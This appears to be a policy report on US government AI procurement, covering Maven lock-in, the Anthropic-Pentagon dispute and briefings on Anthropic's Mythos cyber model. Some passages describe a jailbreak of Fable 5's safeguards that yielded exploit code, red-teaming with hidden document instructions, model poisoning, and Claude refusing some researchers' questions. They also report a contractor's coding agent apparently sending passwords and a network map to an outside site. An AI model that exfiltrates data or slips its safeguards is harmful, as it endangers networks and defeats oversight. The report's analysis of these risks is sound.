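GAO recommended that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, VA and GSA each require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically and send them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. The change would cost little and should help buyers avoid repeating some mistakes, such as leaving data rights out of a contract, but it would not give any agency more technical staff. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 has a similar limit. It directs agencies to assemble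 teams from technical, legal and purchasing staff, which they can do only if they already have the technical staff.

### Project Maven and Palantir

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, has long depended on one company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces its history in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data integration company, stepped in and has been the main industry partner since. Most users know the program through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software, which combines Maven's object detections with other data on one map. An officer can use it to find a target, compare available weapons and order a strike.

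The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System in 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, which it raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Citing a senior official's remarks, Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that about 50,000 people used the software in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The war with Iran accounted for some of the growth.

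The military gained a great deal from this dependence. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to CSIS. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefits, because an exercise is easier than a war. Maven's accuracy was less impressive than its speed. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, says Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in the corps's 2024 evaluations, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

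Maven's buyers also became more skilled. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the program without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. This left the officials unable to hold companies accountable for weekly deliveries. They later wrote performance measures into contracts, built teams that included computer scientists and testers, and gave several companies small trial contracts before committing to larger ones. They said they still needed more training on data rights, even after a two-day meeting on the subject.

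That experience may not move with the software to its new managers. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a permanent program with its own budget line, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that his memo moved oversight from the geospatial agency to the CDAO and put the contracts under the Army's agreement with Palantir. The Pentagon declined to discuss the transition. Pentagon policies did not require Maven's staff to record what they had learned, so whether much of that knowledge reaches the new managers probably depends on which people move.

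The Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement that can run for 10 years and has a $10 billion ceiling, which the Army calls a maximum rather than a commitment. A single agreement saves paperwork and may lower prices, but each separate contract had an end date, when an official had to consider whether another product would be better.

### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that a customer stays even though a rival is better or cheaper. With software like Maven, much of that cost comes from integrating data. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, according to CSIS. Engineers have to connect each source and translate it into a common format, so that a radar track and a drone image of the same truck appear as one object. The government may own the radar data and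 the image, but if the links between them exist only in the supplier's format, a new supplier has to rebuild them.

Proprietary interfaces, through which other programs exchange data with the platform, add to the cost. A company that sells a new detection model has to write software for the platform's interface and update that software whenever the platform's owner changes the interface. Palantir has promoted Maven's ability to take in other companies' tools. This gives the military more choice, but each added tool would have to be reconnected if the military changed platforms.

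The third cost of switching is retraining users. If 100,000 people each needed 20 hours to learn a replacement, retraining would take two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the software has replaced between six and 10 older systems, so the military couldn't simply return to them.

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude model powered Maven's text functions, and found that it could not quickly replace even that one component. Emil Michael, who oversees the CDAO, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. Palantir says its software works with many models, but replacing the platform itself would be much harder because the data connections are built into it and users are accustomed to it.

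Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK and European business, said in October 2026 that customers can operate Maven without the company and that neither Palantir nor the US government can switch it off, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). If he is right, customers need not fear a sudden shutdown, but they would still have to pay to switch to another system. Some of their loyalty also comes from satisfaction with Maven. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven succeeded partly because it had so little structure, and that it probably would have grown more slowly as a formal program. An agency can find out how much of its loyalty is lock-in by exporting a sample of its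 data and asking another company to load it, but it needs its own engineers to judge the result.

### The Accenture order

The CDAO also hires contractors to connect its data. Its War Data Platform, formerly called Advana, supplies data from more than 700 sources to analysts and AI systems. In June 2026, GSA awarded Accenture Federal Services an order on the CDAO's behalf to integrate the platform. The order is worth up to $821 million over one base year and four option years. It covers data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a help desk, according to ExecutiveGov.

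The CDAO and the offices it grew out of have bought this kind of work before. GSA (2020) announced an $800 million order to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for the Joint AI Center, and in 2021 the same firm won a $647 million contract to expand Advana. The Pentagon planned to spread later work among many companies, at a cost of up to $15 billion over 10 years, but canceled that plan in July 2025. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the senior staff who left the CDAO in 2025 included people who worked on Advana, and that at least two former CDAO officials now work for Accenture Federal Services.

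An anonymous former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the award repeated the consulting model behind Advana's failures. The Pentagon answered that more than 50 companies were eligible to compete and that the order requires measurable results within six months. The work had barely begun, so it is too early to say who is right.

HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists the order as "cost plus award fee", which means the government reimburses Accenture's costs and adds a fee that depends on how well officials think the company performed. Agencies use cost reimbursement when they can't define the work well enough to fix a price. The Pentagon says it is using a mix of pricing methods in the first year and will move to fixed prices as the requirements settle. Until then, the CDAO needs staff who can recognize good engineering if the fee is to reward it.

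### Halving the operational test office

The Pentagon's main independent check on the systems it buys is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983. An operational test shows whether ordinary troops can use a system under realistic conditions, which a company's own tests rarely do. The armed services run most of these tests, and the office reviews their plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

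In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the cuts, according to War on the Rocks. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The services can still test those programs, but the organization that wants a system then evaluates it. It is unclear how many of the programs involve AI.

A full staff would not have solved the problem with frontier models. The commentary argues that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, and that the department relies instead on the vendors' own benchmarks. Its authors want more money for testing, so they have reason to stress the shortfall. But Feinberg's memo promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for Maven less than a year after the department halved the office best placed to check them independently.

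### Where contractors are the better choice

Using contractors can be much faster than hiring. The Army ran a three-phase competition for software to replace nine ammunition-management systems and finished in six weeks, according to Observer, but VA officials told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. Contracting saves the most time when the company already has cleared staff, since its new employees need clearances too.

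Contractors also make sense for large, temporary jobs. HigherGov estimates that the Accenture order will employ an average of 897 people, and the CDAO could hardly hire that many for a few years and then dismiss them.

The argument about pay is only partly right. A company can pay an engineer more than the General Schedule allows, and the agency sees only the company's price. But if HigherGov's estimate holds for all five years, the order's ceiling is about $183,000 per worker per year, including overhead and fees. That is below the federal pay ceiling of $197,200, so most of these workers are unlikely to be specialists the government couldn't afford. The agency is mainly paying to get many workers quickly. It gets access to far more expensive talent when it licenses a frontier model, because the developer spreads those salaries over millions of customers.

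Contractors are a poor substitute for staff when an agency has to evaluate a contractor. A company can't give neutral advice on whether to renew its own contract, and it has little reason to point out a cheaper rival. An agency can hire a second company to test the first one's product, as the Army does when it buys test and evaluation services for Project Linchpin. But the tester may hope to work with the seller later, and agency staff still have to decide what to measure and whether the result is good enough.

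## Access to frontier models on classified networks

Agency staff can't judge a model they can't use, and many officials have better access to AI at home than at work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous US official who pays privately for Anthropic's Claude and says 20 minutes on it produces as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI. The portal had no API, which lets a user's own software send requests to a model, and the official couldn't connect it to an inbox or build agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. The time saving is one person's estimate, but the complaint concerns an unclassified system, where access is easiest.

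### How a model reaches a classified network

The public uses frontier models over the internet, by sending text to the company's servers. A classified network has no link to the internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside it. The company must hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the agency needs a secure data center with enough powerful chips to run the model. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon takes six to 18 months to accredit its own facilities, and more than two years for classified or complex ones. A company can avoid much of this wait by renting space in a data center that is already approved.

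An official must then sign an authority to operate, which accepts the security risk of running a system on a government network. Engineers document how the system controls access and stores data, testers look for weaknesses, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that the process can take up to 18 months (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Much of the work is paperwork, and the department is trying out AI agents that could do some of it.

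One service's approval of a system does not oblige another to accept it. In April 2025, for example, the Army blocked the Air Force's chatbot from its networks over data security. Congress has since written mutual acceptance into law, but War on the Rocks calls it "largely aspirational".

A model needs separate approval for each classification level. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, with level 5 covering sensitive unclassified data and level 6 covering information up to secret. It also uses a level 7 for more restricted networks but does not describe it in detail. A model cleared for level 5 can therefore help with a travel policy months before it can summarize a secret report.

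Even an approved model may not be able to read the files an analyst needs, because a model that searched every compartment of intelligence could show analysts material they aren't authorized to see. Incorrect classification also keeps data separated. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in an October 2026 memo that outdated procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

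Combining files creates another risk. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gives the example of a model that reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment data. It could work out which units will be least ready to fight over the next 60 days, although no single document contains that assessment.

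An agency has to repeat part of the process for each update. If a company released a new version every four months and an agency took a year to approve one, analysts would receive a model that was already three versions behind. A new version on an approved system should need a shorter review, so the delay is probably worst for a company's first model. But someone still has to carry each update onto the network, install it and check that the tools built around the old version work with the new one.

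### From service chatbots to GenAI.mil

The armed services at first restricted generative AI. In September 2023, the Space Force told its members to stop using web-based tools on government systems because of data security concerns. The services also built their own chatbots. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT, named after the Pentagon's main unclassified network, NIPRNet, in June 2024, and the Army developed CamoGPT. Staff could use these chatbots with documents that they could not paste into a public website, but each service had to maintain its own chatbot and keep finding better models for it.

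GenAI.mil replaced this piecemeal approach with commercial products for the whole department. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for Impact Level 5, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026, also at Impact Level 5.

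Stanley said at the end of June that the portal had 1.7 million users (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September he said that up to 2 million people a week were using it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the September figure as a minimum. Either way, well over half of the department's 3 to 3.5 million personnel may now use the portal each week. The growth from 80,000 is less certain. Stanley described the 80,000 as everyone in the department who was using AI, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, applied the figure only to commercial tools, which would leave out people using the services' own chatbots (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*).

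Usage figures are also a poor measure of skill or enthusiasm. One official told Vincent that staff are not allowed to bring in work they have not run through AI at least once.

Hegseth planned to offer GenAI.mil "at all classification levels", but the portal was still at level 5 when ChatGPT and Grok joined. Edwards places it at levels 6 and 7 in July, but the same article reports that Stanley was still planning to move it to higher levels. The mention of levels 6 and 7 probably refers to the separate agreements for classified networks that the department signed in May.

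### The 30-day rule

Hegseth tried to shorten the delays. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he directed the CDAO to work with companies to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made the speed of updates "a primary procurement criterion". He also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules not set by law, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to War on the Rocks, a presidential memorandum in June also required new models to be deployed within a month.

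The department has published no figure for how often it meets the deadline, but ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil suggests it often doesn't. OpenAI announced the plan on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and in June it expected to launch in July. Staff got access on August 31, 203 days after the announcement. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff received version 5.4 of the Terra model and that version 5.6 would follow "soon" (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Initial approval is the slowest stage, so the time the department takes to add 5.6 will be a fairer test of whether it meets the deadline.

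A 30-day deadline can leave enough time for a basic evaluation. In the earlier example of a model that summarizes intelligence reports, an agency needed about 300 summaries to rule out an error rate above 1 percent. If comparing each summary with its source takes 20 minutes, one analyst could finish in 100 hours. But the agency would need the test documents, network access and a cleared tester ready on the day of release.

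A model's results on one task are also a poor guide to its performance on another. A War on the Rocks commentary cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task. It also argues that rushed testing could defeat the purpose of the rule, because troops will avoid a model if nobody has documented how it fails.

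### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and in February 2026 it was still the only one. It was available there through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

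Negotiations over the military's use of Claude broke down over two limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on access for "all lawful purposes", and Hegseth's January strategy had ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Officials argued that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company before or after an operation. Tension grew after the military used Claude in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about it afterward, which Anthropic denied.

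President Trump gave the department six months to stop using Claude. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign companies, and barred its products from defense contracts. OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

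Meanwhile, the United States was at war with Iran, and Central Command was using Claude through Maven. It helped generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. The military kept using Claude in combat after the ban, even though its own leaders called it a security risk.

On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. The number of companies rose from one to eight, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are mainly valuable here for their data centers. Signing an agreement does not by itself put a model on the network.

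The change missed Trump's deadline. On September 10, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier, which shows that the department can replace a model in far less than 18 months when it prioritizes the work and the platform around the model is already approved.

Opinions differ on what users lost. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that many officials across the government considered Claude better than its competitors and that military users were slow to give it up. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He led the break with Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying this, and the department has released no comparative tests.

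The courts split because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the designation under a law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation by two votes to one under the other law, which covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The majority decided that this law does not require a hostile motive, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

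According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and to Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would violate its usage rules. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Anthropic was still challenging the decision in November.

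Michael called it a mistake to rely on one model, because even a cooperative supplier can fall behind its competitors. Using several suppliers also protects the military if one withdraws or refuses a use. But it offers less protection against hidden flaws, because every developer trains its own model and supplies the updates. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael worried a rogue developer could deliberately "poison the model" so that it failed the military. More suppliers help here only if the department can test what each one delivers, and War on the Rocks argues that the department has not added the staff or infrastructure to do so.

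After the ban, the department still needed to understand Anthropic's work. Michael treated Mythos, the company's advanced cyber model, as a separate national security question, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won’t Be DOD Vendor*.

### Using a chatbot and testing a model

Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns how to phrase requests and notices some mistakes, mostly in subjects they already know well, but daily use doesn't show how often the model fails or why. To find out, a tester collects documents with known answers, runs the model on all of them, changes one thing at a time and counts the errors. This is slow without an API because someone has to paste in each document by hand.

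Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on an agency's own examples, teaches staff how much the data shapes its behavior. This requires computing power and either access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail, for example by hiding an instruction in a document and checking whether the model follows it. Red-teamers need a separate copy of the model because a shared portal that holds colleagues' files is a poor place for such tests.

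Some units get closer to this work. The Pentagon's GenAI task force sends technical staff to build tools alongside troops. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, told a November conference that an agent built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Soldiers who help build a tool see where it fails, though Hetrick gave no error rate. GenAI.mil had more than 100,000 custom agents by July. Many of them may be chatbots with saved instructions, which can't act on other systems, so the total may not contradict the account of the official who could not build an agent.

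Agencies have strong security reasons to limit access. A secret document pasted into a commercial service ends up on a company's servers, and an agent with broad permissions can do more damage than a careless employee. In October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Anthropic's coding agent to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran there for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026). WIRED found no sign that hackers had reached a classified system. But staff often test tools on the unclassified network before moving them to classified ones, so malicious code could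 reach classified networks the same way.

If the report is accurate, the incident also shows what people may do when the approved tools are worse than the ones they know. Restrictions affect productivity, and they may also lead officials to underestimate what a foreign military could do with a current model if those officials have used only an older one that is cut off from other software.

Agencies could give testers current commercial models, with an API, on isolated computers that hold only public or invented documents. Staff could then measure errors and practice attacks within days of a release without putting secrets at risk. They would still have to repeat the important tests on the classified network, because a model that does well with invented reports may do poorly with the abbreviations, conflicting sources and missing context in real ones.

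## What officials learn from company briefings

Officials often hear what a new frontier model can do from the company that built it, before anyone in their agency has used it. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. More than 40 companies and organizations could already try the model, but CISA could not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Without access, CISA's staff could ask Anthropic questions but could not test the answers.

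### How companies reach officials

Besides attending briefings, officials watch demonstrations, read companies' published reports, meet lobbyists, take calls from executives and work alongside people who came from AI companies.

| Channel | What the official gets | What is often missing | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | The company's test results and its view of the risks | Failed runs, costs and rivals' results | Have government testers repeat a few of the tests |
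| Demonstration | A task the model completes | The number of attempts, and who chose the task | Choose the task and count every attempt |
| System card | Published test methods, scores and known risks | Tests the company did not run, and details it withholds for security | Compare it with outside tests of the same model |
| Lobbying | Arguments for or against a rule | The rule's effect on competitors | Hear from groups with opposite interests |
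| Informal contact | A quick warning or opinion | Evidence and a written record | Ask for the evidence before acting |
| Former company staff | Experience of how a company builds and tests models | Changes since they left, and secrets they must keep | Ask someone from another company or a government laboratory |

Officials can easily misread demonstrations. If a model completes a difficult attack in 30 percent of attempts, a company that tries five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one success to show. An official who sees only that run may assume the model nearly always succeeds. A system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, is more useful because it can include failure rates and because other researchers can dispute it. But officials need expertise to notice when a system card leaves out a test.

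### The Mythos briefings

Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive uses before giving the model to any outsider, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One bug, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, ITPro reported. Anthropic also warned top officials privately about large-scale cyberattacks, according to an Axios report that Fortune (2026) relayed. The company did not release the model to the public, but it let selected organizations use it to find flaws in important software through a program called Project Glasswing.

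The warnings alarmed the White House. After a briefing there, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of five technology companies, including Anthropic, that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to Mint's *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned bank executives. One senior official called the news a "red flashing light", and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026).

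Anthropic also briefed agencies' chief information officers on May 7 and 8 and members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, repeated the company's claims and attributed them to Anthropic, but gave a release date for the model that was a week too late.

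Access to Mythos came more slowly than briefings. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model in April, and the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, was reportedly testing it. CISA got access only in June, according to Defense One (2026). That month, agency technology leaders still lacked clear White House direction on how to obtain and use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026).

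The Trump administration asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organizations and considered an executive order that would have required extended government review of models. In May, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, persuaded President Trump to drop that order, but in June Trump signed a weaker one with voluntary testing.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who led the response, was a longtime Republican Party official. Senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience, so he probably relied on others to judge Anthropic's claims. In November the administration replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

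### How the claims held up

The best public check came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

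A newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in six of 10 attempts in May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be chance. The new version also finished a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier one had failed to finish, which is stronger evidence of progress.

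These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a large advance. They also support Vance's worry about small towns, because the institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. But the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

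The evidence that Mythos was unique is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat the institute's earlier forecast of progress, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to stress this. Anthropic itself had predicted in April that similar capabilities would soon spread.

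In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Software owners can verify each flaw in their own code, but the total came from Anthropic, and the institute did not check it.

At a hearing on June 11, US Senator Mark Warner made a more dramatic claim than Anthropic had made in public. He said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an anonymous official who said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The official may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result. Still, finding a flaw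 is different from using it to break in, and listeners without technical staff could easily miss the difference.

### The phone call about Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account, from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, in which Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

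By the next evening the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Officials had already lost trust in the company. The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that they had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, but about 50 more then got access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials said Anthropic took days to name the additional recipients. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the Korean company's name.

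Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as a request to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and said GPT-5.5 could produce the same results. It later acknowledged that in one instance Fable had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. Government testers could have repeated Amazon's method and tried the same request on rival models, but it is unclear whether anyone did so before the order. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards.

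### Dennis Montgomery's software

Anthropic's main claims held up in outside testing, but the CIA once acted on a vendor's claim that did not. Dennis Montgomery, a programmer at a Nevada company called eTreppid, said his software could find secret al-Qaeda messages in Al Jazeera broadcasts. In December 2003 his findings helped persuade the US government to ask for several transatlantic flights to be cancelled. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times reported in 2011 that French officials then commissioned a study, which concluded that the technology was a fabrication.

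Officials never saw the algorithm, according to Aram Roston's 2009 investigation for Playboy, and former colleagues accused Montgomery of rigging demonstrations for military visitors. Montgomery and his associates nevertheless received more than $20 million in government contracts, including one from the Air Force in 2009. He insisted that the software was genuine and sued Risen for libel, but the courts dismissed the case after he failed to produce the software.

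This case is extreme, since it was probably fraud, and a frontier AI company has many customers who would notice if its product did not work. But the CIA could have protected itself with a simple test, in which its staff hid messages in some recordings, left others alone, and asked Montgomery to tell them apart.

### Why companies exaggerate and play down

A company that wants to sell to the government has a reason to exaggerate. Alarming officials can also help it win favorable rules, such as testing requirements that only large developers can afford. One administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to gain friends across the government, according to an Axios report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*. At the time, the Pentagon had banned the company's products, while the Energy and Treasury departments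 were asking for Mythos. A security expert dismissed the company's warnings as hype (Crilly, *Security expert*, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, and a reputation for having the most powerful model could attract investors.

Anthropic gave up sales by holding Mythos back, and the fear it raised contributed to the decision that took two of its models off the market for more than two weeks. Once the government threatened its product, Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the risk. It stressed in April how far Mythos surpassed other models, then in June that other models could match what the jailbreak revealed. Both claims can be true because they concern different abilities, but the company chose which one to emphasize.

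Officials have incentives too. Ignoring a warning that turns out to be right can end a career, while overreacting is easier to excuse. Agencies that want a new tool benefit from believing in it. Cairncross gained influence from the Mythos response, and officials who disliked Anthropic had a reason to dismiss its claims.

Companies have a strong case for briefing governments, because at first only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do. In April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that the government needs to know about models that will affect national security and the economy, and needs new ways to work with the companies building them (Exame, *Mythos Preview foi apresentado ao governo dos EUA, diz confundador da Anthropic*, 2026). Early notice gives defenders time to fix software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block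 unsafe releases, under a law that requires a fair process based on technical facts. If the company had said nothing to avoid looking like it was selling something, officials would have been less prepared.

### Company staff in government

People who move from AI companies to government can explain what a briefing leaves out, but they may also favor a former employer or share its assumptions. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after only days leading CAISI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason. CAISI lost a leader with rare knowledge of how a frontier company tests its models, though his background would have raised fair questions about his impartiality whenever CAISI judged Anthropic. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a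 cybersecurity officer at Palantir, to lead CISA, and the Army has commissioned technology executives as reserve officers. Several former Biden officials have moved the other way and now work for Anthropic.

Federal ethics rules normally bar new employees for a year from working on contracts and other specific matters that involve a former employer. A former Anthropic employee could not negotiate a contract with Anthropic during that year, but could usually help write a general policy on testing all frontier models. In 2025 the White House waived the stricter law on financial conflicts for Sacks so that he could work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some technology investments. The rules also don't cover sincere beliefs someone acquired at a company, such as confidence in its safety methods.

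### Checks on company claims

Outside testing is the most reliable check, but it can miss weaknesses, and it depends on access that developers have usually granted voluntarily. Before Fable's release, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a method that worked broadly, yet Amazon reported a narrow one within days. Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks were likely, so the tests were still useful, but officials would have been wrong to treat them as a guarantee. In return for the end of the export controls, Anthropic agreed to give designated agencies more early access to future models.

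Repeat tests help because companies keep changing their models. In April the British institute found that Mythos could not complete the industrial attack, but its May results showed that this was no longer true. In June Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the new executive order. A detailed report could help attackers, which is a reason for secrecy, but withholding the assessments leaves Congress, many agencies and outside researchers more dependent on the companies' own accounts.

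Officials can check a company's claims inexpensively by also hearing from its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A rival knows enough to spot an inflated claim and has a reason to point it out, as OpenAI would if Anthropic called its Mythos model unmatched. But rivals are much less likely to challenge claims that benefit them both, such as a prediction that every agency will soon need a frontier model.

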